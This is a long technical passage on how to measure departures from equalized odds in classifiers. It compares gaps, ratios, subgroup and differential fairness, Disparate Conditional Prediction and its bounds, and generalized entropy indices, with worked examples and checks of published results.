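The maximum and the mean of the two gaps can rank classifiers differently. A classifier with gaps of six points and zero has a higher maximum than one with two gaps of four points (six against four), but a lower mean (three against four). The maximum is appropriate when a large gap in either error rate would be unacceptable, however small the other gap is, and the mean when the two kinds of error are about equally serious and the auditor cares about the total. The sum of the gaps ranks classifiers exactly as the mean does, but a limit of five points on the sum is twice as strict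 as the same limit on the mean. None of these measures gives one kind of error more weight than the other. *Common fairness metrics*, a chapter of Fairlearn's user guide, accordingly recommends equalized odds when true and false positives matter about equally.

The signed average can be zero even when error rates differ between groups, so AIF360 is wrong to say that a value of zero "indicates equality of odds". Suppose that the false positive rate is ten points higher in the unprivileged group and the true positive rate is ten points lower. The two gaps cancel and the function returns zero, even though the classifier serves that group worse in both respects. A user reported this in AIF360's public issue tracker in April 2024. Holistic AI's *holisticai.bias.metrics.average_odds_diff* uses the same formula, so it would also return zero for this classifier, which is within the range of −0.1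 to 0.1 that Holistic AI describes as acceptable.

The signed average does have a narrower use. It shows whether the classifier gives positive predictions more readily to one group among people with the same true label. In ProPublica's counts, the false positive rate is 21 points higher for Black defendants and the true positive rate is 20 points higher, so the signed average is about 21 points. But averaging the signed gaps in false positive and false negative rates gives less than one point from the same data, because the false negative rate is 20 points lower for Black defendants. Taking absolute values before averaging removes this problem. Fairlearn's developers did this when they added the option to average, though one of them still advised users to report the two error rates separately to make any trade-off between them explicit.

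### Comparing many groups

With more than two groups, the auditor also has to decide which to compare. By default, Fairlearn subtracts the smallest group rate from the largest. It can instead compare each group with the whole population and return the largest gap. Oracle's fairness library compares each group with everyone outside it and by default averages the gaps. An auditor can also compare every pair of groups, but this gives a new measure only if the auditor averages the gaps, because the largest gap between any pair is the largest rate minus the smallest.

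Two cases each have ten groups with equal numbers of truly negative people. In the first, one group has a false positive rate of 15% and the other nine have 5%. In the second, five groups have a rate of 15% and five have 5%.

| Method | One group at 15% | Five groups at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Largest minus smallest | 10 points | 10 points |
| Largest gap from the whole population | 9 points | 5 points |
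| Mean gap from the whole population | 1.8 points | 5 points |
| Mean gap from everyone outside the group | 2 points | 5.6 points |
| Mean over all 45 pairs | 2 points | 5.6 points |

The difference between the largest and smallest error rates does not show how many groups are badly off. An average does, but it shrinks as the number of well-treated groups grows, which makes a single mistreated group look like a minor problem. When groups differ in size, comparing each one with the whole population can produce the largest gap for the group that the classifier treats better, because a large group pulls the overall rate towards its own. For Classifier 3, the overall false positive rate is 5.2%. Group A's rate is 0.8 points higher, and group B's is 3.2 points lower.

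Another weakness of subtracting the smallest error rate from the largest is that one person can change the result greatly when groups are small. An example in Fairlearn's user guide applies a classifier to 18 people in three groups and gets an equalized odds difference of 1.0 and a ratio of 0.0, the worst possible scores. The false positive rates are 100% (two out of two people), 67% (two out of three) and 0% (none out of one). If the classifier had wrongly flagged that last person as well, the difference would have fallen to 0.33 and the ratio would have risen to 0.67, so one more mistake would have made the classifier look much fairer. With many small groups, the largest and smallest rates will often be due to sampling error.

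AIF360's standard functions compare only two sets of people, so a user with ten groups must merge them into two or run the comparison repeatedly.

### Weighting subgroups by size

Checking a few listed groups can miss a disparity that appears only in their combinations. Suppose that a classifier wrongly flags every truly negative Black man and white woman, and no truly negative Black woman or white man. If the four combinations are equally common, the false positive rate is 50% for each race and for each sex, although it is 100% in two combinations and zero in the others. Kearns and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this problem and proposed a measure that covers a large family of overlapping subgroups. For false positives, the violation in a subgroup S is

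P(S, Y = 0) × |P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, S)|.

The violation for a subgroup S is the product of two factors. The first is the share of the whole population who belong to S and are truly negative, and the second is the gap between the overall false positive rate and the rate in S. The classifier's degree of violation is the largest such product over all the subgroups in the family.

For group B under Classifier 1, the first factor is 0.18 (1,800 of 10,000 people) and the second is 3.2 points (6% minus the overall 2.8%), so the violation is 0.0058. The classifier flags 108 truly negative people in B, compared with about 50 at the overall rate. The excess of about 58 people is 0.58% of the population. Group A has the same value because it has about 58 fewer false positives than it would at the overall rate. Classifier 3 also scores 0.0058, and Classifier 2 scores 0.0086.

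The weight keeps tiny subgroups from dominating the result. Without it, an auditor searching through thousands of combinations would almost always find one with a handful of members and an extreme error rate. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, omits the weight from its version of the condition for positive predictions, so its formula measures something different. But the weight makes severe harm to a small minority look minor. If truly negative members of a subgroup make up 1% of the population and their false positive rate is 50 points above the overall rate, the violation is only 0.005, less than Classifier 1's. An auditor concerned about a particular small group should look at its unweighted gap.

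Finding the worst subgroup is hard when there are many to check, and twenty yes-or-no attributes already give more than a million combinations. Kearns and colleagues proved that the search is equivalent to a known learning problem, here finding a simple rule that uses only protected attributes to predict which truly negative people the classifier will flag. If a rule does noticeably better than chance, it identifies a subgroup with an unusual false positive rate. No fast method is known to work in every case, but ordinary machine-learning methods often do well enough, and AIF360 includes such a search. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that no mistreated subgroup exists, since the method may have missed one.

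### Differential fairness

Foulds and colleagues (2020), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, also wanted to protect combinations of attributes, but they chose ratios and gave every group equal weight. Their measure, differential fairness, is the smallest number ε for which

e^(−ε) ≤ P(Ŷ = z | G = g)/P(Ŷ = z | G = h) ≤ e^ε

for every predicted label z and every pair of groups g and h. Equivalently, ε is the largest absolute value of the natural logarithm of any of these ratios. It is zero when all groups receive each prediction equally often. The logarithm makes the order of the groups irrelevant, since a ratio of 3 and a ratio of 1/3 both give 1.10. The form comes from differential privacy, a standard that limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person.

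In the example, Classifier 1 gives a positive prediction to 9.8% of group A and 13.4% of group B. The ratio of these rates is 1.37, so ε is 0.31. The negative predictions have a ratio of 1.04 and do not affect the result. Classifier 3 also has an ε of 0.31, and Classifier 2 has an ε of 0.19.

As defined, the measure ignores the true label, so it measures how far a classifier departs from equal selection rates. A perfect classifier would score 1.20 in the mortgage example. To measure departures from equalized odds instead, an auditor can calculate the same ratios separately for each true label and take the largest logarithm. The classifiers then score 1.10, 0.26 and 1.10. Because this version covers every predicted label, it includes both the false positive rate and the true negative rate, and swapping the label names no longer changes the score.

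If one of the two rates in a ratio is zero, ε is infinite. The AIF360 version therefore adds a small constant to each count before dividing (smoothing). This keeps ε finite, but for a very small group the constant can affect the result as much as the data does.

### Published relaxations that disagree

Researchers have used several of these measures to train classifiers that approximately satisfy equalized odds. Sabato and colleagues (2022) compare two approaches. Donini and colleagues limit the absolute gap between groups. Calmon and colleagues limit ratios, either between every pair of groups or between each group and a target distribution. Society might choose this target, or it might be the classifier's overall pattern of predictions. Their constraint doesn't depend on the true label, so it has to be applied within each true label to match equalized odds. Xue uses a sum of differences,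 and Wang and colleagues use a maximum.

These choices can change whether a classifier passes. With a limit of five points on each gap, Classifier 1 passes and Classifier 2 fails. If the smaller error rate must instead be at least half the larger, the results are reversed. A classifier with gaps of four points in both error rates passes a five-point limit on the larger gap but fails the same limit on the sum of the gaps. So a statement that a classifier "satisfies equalized odds to within 0.05" is hard to interpret without the formula.

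### When error rates are close to zero

Gaps and ratios differ most when errors are rare. If a screening test for a rare disease has false positive rates of 0.1% in one group and 0.4% in another, the gap is 0.3 percentage points, which would pass almost any limit, but the ratio is 4. If the group with the higher rate has ten million healthy members, 30,000 more of them get a false alarm than would at the lower rate. Sabato and colleagues object that a gap-based measure will be close to zero for every reasonable classifier when some labels are very rare.

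Sabato and colleagues object to ratios because they have no upper limit. If one group's error rate falls from 0.1% to 0.001% while the other's stays at 0.4%, the ratio rises from 4 to 400, although the gap grows by only about 0.1 percentage points. Calmon and colleagues themselves warned against using ratios when one of the rates is very small. Yeh and colleagues' version of the ratio cannot exceed one, but it reaches one whenever only one group has no errors, so rates of 0% and 0.01% score the same as rates of 0% and 100%. Sabato and colleagues proposed DCP, which measures unfairness as a share of the population, partly to avoid both problems.

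Yeh and colleagues worked out how tightly the gap between two error rates constrains the ratio measure. If both rates lie between a and b and the gap is d, the ratio measure lies between d/b and d/(a + d). For rates between 1% and 41%, a gap of four percentage points allows any value from 0.10 to 0.80. For rates between 55% and 95%, the same gap allows only values from 0.04 to 0.07, so either measure can be used.

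They then drew 1.5 million sets of random parameters for a simple classifier on each of two datasets, COMPAS and a collection of true and false political statements. When the classifiers could not use race or party, or close substitutes for them, the gaps in false positive and false negative rates fell within a much narrower range, but the ratio measure still ranged from zero to one. A developer who promises a small gap may therefore be promising something that would have happened anyway. Most random classifiers are poor, however, so these results show what is possible rather than what is typical of tools in use. In a separate experiment with classifiers trained for both accuracy and fairness, one training method gave nearly the same results whether it penalised the gap or the ratio. Another, which guarantees with high confidence that a limit holds, sometimes kept the gap in false negative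 rates on COMPAS small but left the ratio measure large.

Yeh and colleagues conclude that researchers should prefer the ratio unless the application gives a reason to use the gap, and should report both if they use the gap. Their case is convincing for rare errors but weaker as a general rule, because the ratio is much stricter than the gap only when the rates are low. With true positive rates of 99% and 96%, for example, the ratio measure is 0.03, the same as the gap after rounding.

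The gap is the better choice when the question is how many more people a classifier harms. If each false positive sends an innocent person to court for a day, Classifier 2 imposes 108 extra days on group B and Classifier 1 imposes 72, even though Classifier 2 has the smaller ratio. A ratio is more useful when mistakes are rare but serious, such as wrongful arrests after a mistaken face match, and the question is whether one group bears several times the risk of another. The ratio should then compare error rates, and each group should have enough errors that one more or one fewer would not change the ratio much.

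## The share of people predicted differently from a common baseline

Gaps and ratios compare error rates without showing how many people a disparity involves. Under Disparate Conditional Prediction (DCP), a fair classifier follows one pattern for everyone with the same true label. DCP is the smallest share of people whose predictions would have to depart from a common pattern to produce the observed error rates. A DCP of 3% means that the error rates could have arisen from one pattern for 97% of people and other patterns for the remaining 3%.

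Sabato and Yom-Tov (2020) introduced the measure for two labels in *Bounding the Fairness and Accuracy of Classifiers from Population Statistics*, partly for auditors who see only published totals. Sabato and colleagues later extended it to any number of labels and in 2025 gave it its present name. The fullest account of the two-label case is *Bounding the Fairness of a Classifier Using Population-Level Statistics*, by Sabato and Yom-Tov (2026).

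### A baseline and deviations from it

Take the people in one group who share a true label, such as the truly negative people in group B. The model behind DCP pretends that the classifier tosses a weighted coin for each of them. With probability 1 − η, it draws the prediction from the baseline, a single set of prediction probabilities that all groups share. With probability η, it draws the prediction from some other set, which can differ from group to group. In symbols,

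P(Ŷ = z | Y = y, G = g) = (1 − η) × B(z | y) + η × N(z | y, g).

Here B is the baseline, N is the deviation, and η (the Greek letter eta) is the deviating share of the people in group g with true label y. Each combination of group and true label has its own η. Multiplying each η by the share of the population in that combination and adding up gives the share of all people who deviate:

DCP = the smallest possible value of Σ P(G = g, Y = y) × η(g, y).

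DCP is defined as the smallest share because many baselines fit the same error rates. Setting every η to one, so that everybody deviates, would fit any data. DCP uses the baseline that leaves the fewest people outside it, which is the choice most favorable to the classifier. An auditor who fixed the baseline in advance, for example at the error rates a company promised, would get the same number or a higher one.

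The coin is only a modelling device. Real classifiers rarely work this way, and the model does not identify which individuals deviate.

### The distance from a given baseline

With two labels, each group has one error rate for each true label. Suppose the baseline error rate is a and the group's is b.

If the group's rate is higher, some of its members must get extra errors. The deviation that involves the fewest people is one that always errs. Correct predictions then come only from the people who follow the baseline, so 1 − b = (1 − η)(1 − a). If the group's rate is lower, the cheapest deviation never errs, and b = (1 − η)a. Solving for η gives the deviation function:

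- η(a, b) = 1 − (1 − b)/(1 − a) when b is above a
- η(a, b) = 1 − b/a when b is below a
- η(a, b) = 0 when they are equal.

In Classifier 1, the false positive rate is 2% in group A and 6% in group B. With A's rate as the baseline, the deviating share of truly negative people in B is 1 − 0.94/0.98, or about 4.1%, which is about 73 of the 1,800 people. The other 1,727 follow the baseline and include about 35 false positives. Adding the 73 gives the observed 108.

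The function is very asymmetrical. Raising the false positive rate from a baseline of 2% to 6% requires predicting differently for 4.1% of a group, but lowering it from 6% to 2% requires doing so for 67%. Because the coin flip doesn't depend on the baseline's prediction, false positives can't be singled out, and the model has to exempt two thirds of the whole group to remove two thirds of them.

### Finding the best baseline

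The baseline could be any number from 0 to 1, but with two labels an auditor needs to try only a few. If one group's rate b is fixed and the baseline a varies, the curve of η falls to zero at a = b and then rises, and it is concave (arched) on each side of that point. The total number of deviating people is a weighted sum of these curves, so it is also concave between any two neighbouring group rates, and its lowest point there is at one of the two ends. Sabato and Yom-Tov therefore check only the groups' own rates, together with 0 and 1.

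A search for the best baseline can skip 0 and 1 unless they are group rates. Raising the baseline from 0 to the lowest group rate brings it closer to every group's rate, so 0 never does better than the lowest rate. By the same argument, 1 never does better than the highest rate.

All three example classifiers have a false negative rate of 20% in both groups, so with a baseline of 20%, truly positive people add nothing to the deviating share. Truly negative people in group A make up 72% of the whole population, and those in group B make up 18%. The table gives the share of the whole population that deviates from each candidate baseline.

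| Baseline false positive rate | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Classifier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.52% | 19.08% | 4.68% |
| Group A's rate | **0.73%** | **1.35%** | 12.00% |
| Group B's rate | 48.00% | 16.62% | **2.94%** |
| 100% | 87.48% | 70.92% | 85.32% |

The smallest number in each column is the DCP. In a population of 10,000, the three DCPs correspond to about 73, 135 and 294 people. For Classifier 3, the best baseline is the rate of the smaller group, so the majority counts as deviating.

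With only two groups, a shortcut shows which rate will be the baseline. It is the lower one unless the group with more errors has more wrong predictions than the other group has correct ones. In Classifier 3, group A has 432 false positives and group B has 1,764 correct negative predictions, so the baseline is B's 2%. When the lower rate is the baseline, the number of deviating people is

(higher rate − lower rate) × people in the worse-off group/(1 − lower rate).

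The numerator is the number of errors the worse-off group would avoid if it had the other group's error rate. For false positives, the numerators were 72, 108 and 288. With two groups and a fairly accurate classifier, DCP is therefore little more than the avoidable errors as a share of the population.

The same calculation works when both error rates differ. In ProPublica's counts for COMPAS, the best baseline combines the white defendants' false positive rate of 23% with the Black defendants' false negative rate of 28%. About 502 Black defendants who were not rearrested and 265 white defendants who were rearrested deviate from this baseline. Together they make up 12.5% of the 6,150 defendants. Neither group has both of the baseline's error rates, because the baseline is chosen separately for each true label.

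### What a deviating person is

With a DCP of 2.94%, fewer than 2.94% of people would have received another prediction under equal treatment, because some people who deviate in the model get the prediction that the baseline would have given them anyway. In Classifier 2, for example, the model gives 135 people in group B a positive prediction outright. At the baseline rate of 20%, 27 of them would have received one regardless, so the other 108 are the avoidable false positives.

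DCP also differs from the smallest number of predictions that someone would have to change to make the error rates equal. That number is 72 for Classifier 1 and 108 for Classifier 2, close to the avoidable errors. It is also 72 for Classifier 3, because 72 more false positives in group B would raise its rate to A's 6%. DCP rules out this option by counting 1,200 people for a baseline of 6%. This seems reasonable, since harming more people in B is a poor remedy for harm in A, but it results from the coin and not from any moral principle in the definition.

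The people who deviate from the baseline can also be the ones the classifier favors. Suppose a population has 9,000 truly negative people in one group, with a false positive rate of 30%, and 1,000 in another, with a rate of 10%. The first group's 2,700 errors outnumber the second group's 900 correct predictions, so the baseline is the higher rate. About 667 people in the smaller group then deviate from it by being spared a false positive. Like the absolute value of a gap, DCP does not show who is worse off.

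### How large DCP can be

Sabato and Yom-Tov prefer DCP to gaps and ratios because it always lies between 0 and 1, is zero only when equalized odds holds, and is on the same scale as the error rate, since both are shares of the population. These properties hold, but short derivations show that the usable range is much narrower than 0 to 1 and changes from case to case.

If the baseline never errs, a is zero and η(0, b) = b, so the share of people who deviate from it equals the classifier's overall error rate. DCP is the minimum over all baselines, so it cannot exceed that rate, which is 4.52%, 21.08% and 6.68% for the three example classifiers.

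Because DCP is a share of the whole population, it can be low even when a classifier treats a small group very unfairly. Suppose a classifier is perfect for 98% of the population and wrong half the time for a minority that makes up the other 2%. Its error rate and its DCP are both 1%, although the gap in error rates is 50 points.

Group sizes also limit how high DCP can go. The largest group's confusion matrix can serve as the baseline, in which case nobody in that group deviates and at worst everybody else does. DCP therefore cannot exceed the combined share of the other groups. In the running example, no classifier could have a DCP above 20%, however badly it treated group B.

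The maximum DCP depends on the number of labels. With two labels, a baseline that never errs differs from the classifier on everyone the classifier gets wrong, and a baseline that always errs differs on everyone the classifier gets right. These two shares of the population add up to 100%, so the smaller is at most 50%. DCP for two labels therefore ranges from 0 to 50%. The same argument with k labels gives a maximum of 1 − 1/k.

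Sabato and colleagues (2022) calculated DCP for classifiers trained on two standard datasets. The Adult classifiers predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The "reweighted" versions give the positive label more weight in the calculation.

| Classifier | Protected attribute | DCP | Error rate | Share outside the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Sex | 5.10% | 16.18% | 33.3% |
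| Adult | Race | 4.79% | 16.18% | 14.3% |
| Adult, reweighted | Sex | 7.49% | 17.33% | 33.3% |
| Adult, reweighted | Race | 6.00% | 17.33% | 14.3% |
| COMPAS | Race | 10.44% | 33.93% | 41.0% |
| COMPAS, reweighted | Race | 10.91% | 33.98% | 41.0% |

The first Adult classifier has a slightly lower DCP for race than for sex. But 86% of the people in the data are white, which limits how high the DCP for race can be. The DCP for race is a third of the maximum that the group sizes allow, while the DCP for sex is less than a sixth of its maximum. A report should give these maximums next to the DCP, because a low DCP can reflect a small minority group rather than a small disparity.

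DCP and error share a scale, so they can be added together. Sabato and Yom-Tov combine them in a weighted average called discrepancy, which lets an organisation give different weights to wrong predictions and deviating people. A deviating person's prediction may also be an error, in which case the sum counts the same harm twice.

### Merging labels and splitting groups

Sabato and colleagues also show that DCP never rises when an auditor merges predicted labels, for example by treating votes for two similar parties as the same prediction. If a baseline and a set of deviations reproduce the original predictions, then merging the labels in all three keeps the equation true with the same η, so the new minimum cannot be higher. This property is desirable because an auditor who ignores some distinctions should not find more unfairness as a result.

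A similar argument applies to groups. If two groups each fit a baseline with some deviating people, the merged group fits the same baseline with no more deviating people in total. So merging groups never raises DCP, and splitting them never lowers it. An audit by state of residence will tend to give a higher DCP than an audit of the same predictions by region. DCP is always a share of the population, so its meaning stays the same regardless of how many groups or labels there are, as Sabato and colleagues say in their 2025 paper. But its values are not comparable between a coarse division and a fine one. Chance differences between small groups make comparison harder still when the rates come from a limited sample.

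### Rare labels

Sabato and Yom-Tov's claim about rare labels needs the most correction. They write that DCP will be high if a rare disease is twice as likely to be wrongly diagnosed in one group as in another, while they expect gaps to be near zero.

Suppose that a million people belong to two equal groups and that 500 people in each have a disease. A test misses 20% of the sick people in the first group and 40% in the second, and its error rate among healthy people is the same in both. If the baseline miss rate is 20%, η for the sick people in the second group is 1 − 0.6/0.8, or 25%. This means that 125 of them deviate from the baseline, so the DCP is 125 in a million, or 0.0125%.

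No test could do much worse on missed diagnoses as measured by DCP, because people with a given true label can add at most their share of the population to it, and at most half that share when there are two labels. Here, missed diagnoses can add at most 0.05%. The gap in false negative rates is 20 points because those rates are calculated only among sick people. In this case, the rarity of the disease makes DCP tiny but doesn't affect the gap, which is the opposite of the claim.

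Perhaps "wrongly diagnosed" refers to healthy people who get a false alarm. If the false positive rates are 0.1% and 0.2%, the gap is indeed close to zero, at 0.1 percentage points. But the DCP is only about 0.05%, so it is not high on this reading either.

A possible remedy is to divide DCP by the prevalence of the condition. Sabato and Yom-Tov do this in a study of classifiers that guess from search queries who has cancer, where they divide both DCP and error by the overall rate of each cancer to make the different cancers comparable. In the example of missed diagnoses, dividing 0.0125% by the prevalence of 0.1% gives 12.5%, which is the share of sick people who deviate.

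Dividing the whole DCP by the prevalence of the disease can give more than 100%, because the DCP also counts deviations among healthy people. With false positive rates of 0.1% and 0.4%, for example, about 1,500 healthy people deviate, and dividing that number by the 1,000 sick people gives 150%. Dividing each true label's contribution by that label's prevalence is cleaner. The result is then always a share of the people with that label, and an auditor can report missed diagnoses and false alarms separately.

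### More than two labels

With several labels, one deviating share has to account for the differences in all of a group's predictions at once. Sabato and colleagues prove that the share is the largest of the values that the deviation function gives for the separate predicted labels. So

DCP = Σ over y of min over B of Σ over g of P(G = g, Y = y) × max over z of η(B(z | y), P(Ŷ = z | Y = y, G = g)).

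For each true label y, the formula finds the row of baseline probabilities, summing to one, that leaves the fewest people deviating. An equivalent rule, easier to use by hand, is to divide the group's rate by the baseline's rate for each label the baseline sometimes predicts, take the smallest ratio, and subtract it from one. This works because the part of the predictions that follows the baseline cannot contain more of any label than the group receives.

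The two groups of heart attack patients from the earlier example show how this works. Suppose that the groups have equal numbers of patients.

| Baseline | Anxiety | Stroke | Heart attack | Deviating, first group | Deviating, second group | Deviating, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group's rates | 5% | 25% | 70% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Second group's rates | 30% | 0% | 70% | 83% | 0% | 42% |
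| No mistakes | 0% | 0% | 100% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Best baseline | 6.7% | 0% | 93.3% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

If the baseline ever predicts a stroke, the whole second group deviates, because it never receives that prediction. The best baseline therefore never predicts a stroke. It also contains two rates, 6.7% and 93.3%, that belong to neither group and are not 0% or 100%. The shortcut for two labels no longer works. Sabato and colleagues know of no efficient way to find the exact answer in general, so they calculate lower and upper bounds instead.

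### The lower bound

The lower bound simplifies the problem in two ways, neither of which can increase the answer. It drops the requirement that the baseline's probabilities add up to one, so each predicted label can have the baseline rate that minimizes its number of deviating people. It also totals the deviating people for one predicted label at a time and takes the largest total, instead of using each group's own worst label. This leaves a set of two-label problems, which can again be solved by trying only 0, 1 and the groups' own rates as the baseline rate.

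For the heart attack patients, the anxiety predictions alone give 13.2%, the stroke predictions 12.5% and the correct predictions zero. The lower bound is the largest of these, 13.2%, which is about half the true value of 25%. These figures use baseline rates of 5%, 0% and 70%, which add up to only 75%, so no real baseline could have all three.

The bound is quick to calculate, even for 50 states and ten labels. The number of steps grows with the square of the number of groups and the square of the number of labels.

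### The upper bound

DCP is the minimum over all valid baselines, so any one of them gives an upper bound. The difficulty is finding one that gives a tight bound. The average of the groups' confusion matrices is often a poor baseline, though it seems a natural choice. If one group never receives a certain prediction but the average includes it at even a small rate, that entire group counts as deviating.

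Sabato and colleagues start with a greedy method, which makes one choice at a time and never revises it. For each true label, the method first treats all mistakes as the same, which reduces the problem to two labels, and finds the best baseline rate of correct predictions. It then separates one kind of mistake from the rest and finds the best split of the remaining probability between them. It repeats this step until every label is separate. The order of the labels can affect the result, so they try ten random orders and keep the best result.

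They then improve this starting point with sequential linear programming. A linear programme finds the lowest value of a straight-line formula subject to straight-line limits, and standard software solves such problems quickly. The DCP formula is curved, so the method replaces it with straight-line approximations again and again:

1. Give each group one number for its deviating share, and require it to be at least as large as the deviation function for every predicted label. The quantity to minimise is then a simple weighted sum of these numbers.
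2. Replace each curved deviation function by its tangent at the current baseline.
3. Solve the resulting linear programme to get a proposed new baseline.
4. Move towards the proposal, shortening the step if necessary so that the true number of deviating people falls.
5. Repeat until the baseline hardly changes.

Rates near 0 and 1 are a problem because the curve is extremely steep there. If a classifier never predicts a certain label for a group, none of the group counts as deviating for that label when the baseline is exactly zero, but the whole group does when the baseline is one in a million. Sabato and colleagues avoid this by keeping all rates at least 0.00001 away from 0 and 1, which they consider harmless because the rates come from finite data.

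The method finds a baseline that no small change can improve, but it may not be the best one. For the heart attack patients, the greedy method starts with 70% correct predictions, which fits both groups perfectly. It then makes the remaining 30% mistaken predictions of anxiety, because that gives the lowest total at this step. The result is the same as the second group's own row, and 42% of patients deviate from it. Every small change raises that share, so a search that starts from this baseline never leaves it, even though a baseline without mistakes gives 30% and the best baseline gives 25%.

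### Results on census and birth records

Sabato and colleagues tested the bounds on classifiers that predict US Census attributes with three to ten possible values. The protected attribute is the state where a person works. The ratio of each upper bound to its lower bound shows how precisely the DCP is known, and a ratio of 1.00 means it is known almost exactly.

| Type of classifier | Number tested | Lowest ratio | Median ratio | Highest ratio |
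|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 15 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 2.85 |
| Nearest neighbour | 17 | 1.21 | 1.43 | 2.59 |
| Neural network | 17 | 1.02 | 1.28 | 2.60 |

Only ten of the 49 ratios are within 10% of 1.00, and none of those ten is for a nearest-neighbour classifier, so the paper's description of the ratios as close to 1.00 in most cases is generous. Still, 35 of the 49 are below 1.5, which is often precise enough to be useful. The greedy start followed by linear programming gave the best upper bound, or tied for it, in all but one case. The average matrix did far worse. For a tree with nine labels, it gave an upper bound of 86.17%, compared with 6.17% for the full method.

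A few individual classifiers show what the bounds can and cannot establish.

| Classifier | Labels | Error rate | Lower bound on DCP | Best published upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 3 | 1.85% | 1.85% | 1.85% |
| Decision tree | 3 | 1.96% | 1.96% | 1.96% |
| Decision tree | 3 | 3.36% | 2.65% | 3.81% |
| Decision tree | 8 | 22.61% | 8.29% | 23.61% |
| Decision tree | 9 | 21.54% | 5.03% | 6.17% |
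| Neural network | 3 | 13.31% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

DCP cannot exceed the error rate, but the published upper bound for the tree with eight labels is a percentage point above it. The bound should be 22.61%, which lowers the ratio from 2.85 to 2.73. One of the three-label trees has the same problem. Its upper bound should be 3.36% instead of 3.81%, which lowers its ratio from 1.44 to 1.27. In both cases, the search evidently stopped at a poor baseline. Users of the method can prevent this with almost no extra computation by also trying a baseline that makes no mistakes.

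In the first two rows, DCP equals the error rate to two decimal places, so no common pattern of mistakes does noticeably better than a perfect baseline. The lower bound equals the error rate exactly only if, for every true label the classifier sometimes gets wrong, there is at least one state where it makes no mistakes on that label. The mistakes are therefore unevenly spread across states, but these classifiers are among the most accurate in the experiment.

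By contrast, the neural network in the last row is wrong about 13% of people but has almost no DCP. A classifier that gives nearly everybody the same label would produce this pattern.

The second set of experiments used records of about 3.8 million US births in 2017. Three classifiers used information available beforehand to predict which of five types of labour, such as spontaneous or Caesarean, would occur. The table gives the lower and upper bounds on DCP, or one figure where they are equal.

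| | Decision tree | Nearest neighbour | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 30.8% | 24.6% | 22.43% |
| DCP by attendant at the birth | 1.91–2.08% | 1.80–1.82% | 1.03–1.04% |
| DCP by father's race | 0.92–1.28% | 1.17–1.18% | 0.67% |
| DCP by mother's race | 0.65–1.12% | 0.61–0.62% | 0.58% |
| DCP by who pays | 1.74–1.89% | 1.73–1.75% | 1.21% |

The bounds are tight for two of the three classifiers. They are looser for the tree, with a ratio of 1.71 for mother's race, although the paper's text gives 1.58 as the highest ratio in these experiments. All three classifiers make many mistakes, but they make them in similar proportions across groups, so DCP stays around 2% or below. In the full dataset, the neural network's 0.58% for mother's race corresponds to about 22,000 births. Whether that is a lot depends partly on which types of labour are involved. A DCP summed over all five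 types does not show this, but an auditor can report the contribution of each true label separately.

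## Inequality indices and distances between score distributions

Gaps, ratios and DCP all compare the groups' error rates. Other measures use how much each person gains or loses from a prediction, or the risk scores behind the predictions. Several use mathematics from economists' work on income inequality.

### Benefits and generalized entropy

Speicher and colleagues compare the label each person receives with the label that person deserves. They assume that the positive label is the desirable one, such as approval for a loan. For a person with true label y and predicted label ŷ, the benefit is

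b = ŷ − y + 1.

A correct prediction gives a benefit of 1, a false positive 2 and a false negative 0. A generalized entropy index then measures how unequal the benefits are. For n people with an average benefit of μ, it is

E = 1/(nα(α − 1)) × Σ [(b/μ)^α − 1].

The sum runs over all n people, and α is a constant that the auditor chooses (0 and 1 need separate formulas). Speicher and colleagues set α to 2 in their experiments, which makes the index half the square of the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). The formula is worth checking when copied from a later paper, because *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) prints α(1 − α) in the denominator, which reverses the sign of every result.

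Suppose a classifier is right about eight of ten people and makes one false positive and one false negative. The average benefit is 1. With α = 2, each correct prediction adds 1² − 1 = 0 to the sum, the false positive adds 2² − 1 = 3, and the false negative adds 0² − 1 = −1. The sum is 2, and dividing by 10 × 2 × 1 gives an index of 0.1.

That is half the error rate, as it is whenever a classifier makes as many false positives as false negatives. Classifiers P and Q from the earlier ten-person example both do, so their error rates of 40% and 60% give indices of 0.2 and 0.3, and the index gives no information there beyond the number of errors.

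The case for the index rests on its axioms, which economists first proposed for incomes:

- Anonymity: it makes no difference which person has which benefit.
- Population invariance: copying the whole population changes nothing.
- Transfer principle: moving benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their order, lowers the index.
- Zero normalization: the index is zero when everybody has the same benefit.
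- Scale invariance: multiplying every benefit by the same number changes nothing.
- Decomposability: the index splits exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them.

The economist Anthony Shorrocks showed that, roughly, generalized entropy indices are the only smooth measures with all these properties. The transfer principle also makes sense for classifiers, because moving one unit of benefit from a false positive to a false negative corrects both predictions.

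### Inequality between and within groups

The between-group part is the index we would get if everybody received their own group's average benefit. The within-group part is a weighted sum of the indices inside each group. The weight for group g is (n_g/n) × (μ_g/μ)^α, where n_g is the number of people in the group and μ_g is their average benefit. Other inequality measures, such as the Gini index, do not split this cleanly. *Understanding Classical Decomposability of Inequality Measures* (2026) shows that subtracting the within-group part of such a measure from its total can leave a negative between-group part.

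The split changes the comparison of P and Q:

| Classifier | Total | Between groups | Within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.200 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| Q | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 |

Q produces one false positive and one false negative in each group, so the average benefit is 1 in every group and there is no inequality between groups by this measure. However, its false positive rate is 33% in one group and 100% in the other two, so a between-group part of zero does not imply equalized odds.

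Equalized odds does not guarantee a between-group part of zero either. Jin, Gim and colleagues (2022) prove in *A Fair Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalized Entropy* that equalized odds makes this part zero when base rates are equal. The mortgage classifier satisfies equalized odds, but its groups have different base rates, so their average benefits are 0.97 and 1.20, and the between-group part is about 0.005.

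To measure departures from equalized odds, Speicher and colleagues suggest computing an inequality index over only the truly negative people, with a benefit of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a false positive. The between-group part of this index is zero exactly when the groups have equal false positive rates. A second index does the same for false negatives.

### Reducing one part can raise the total

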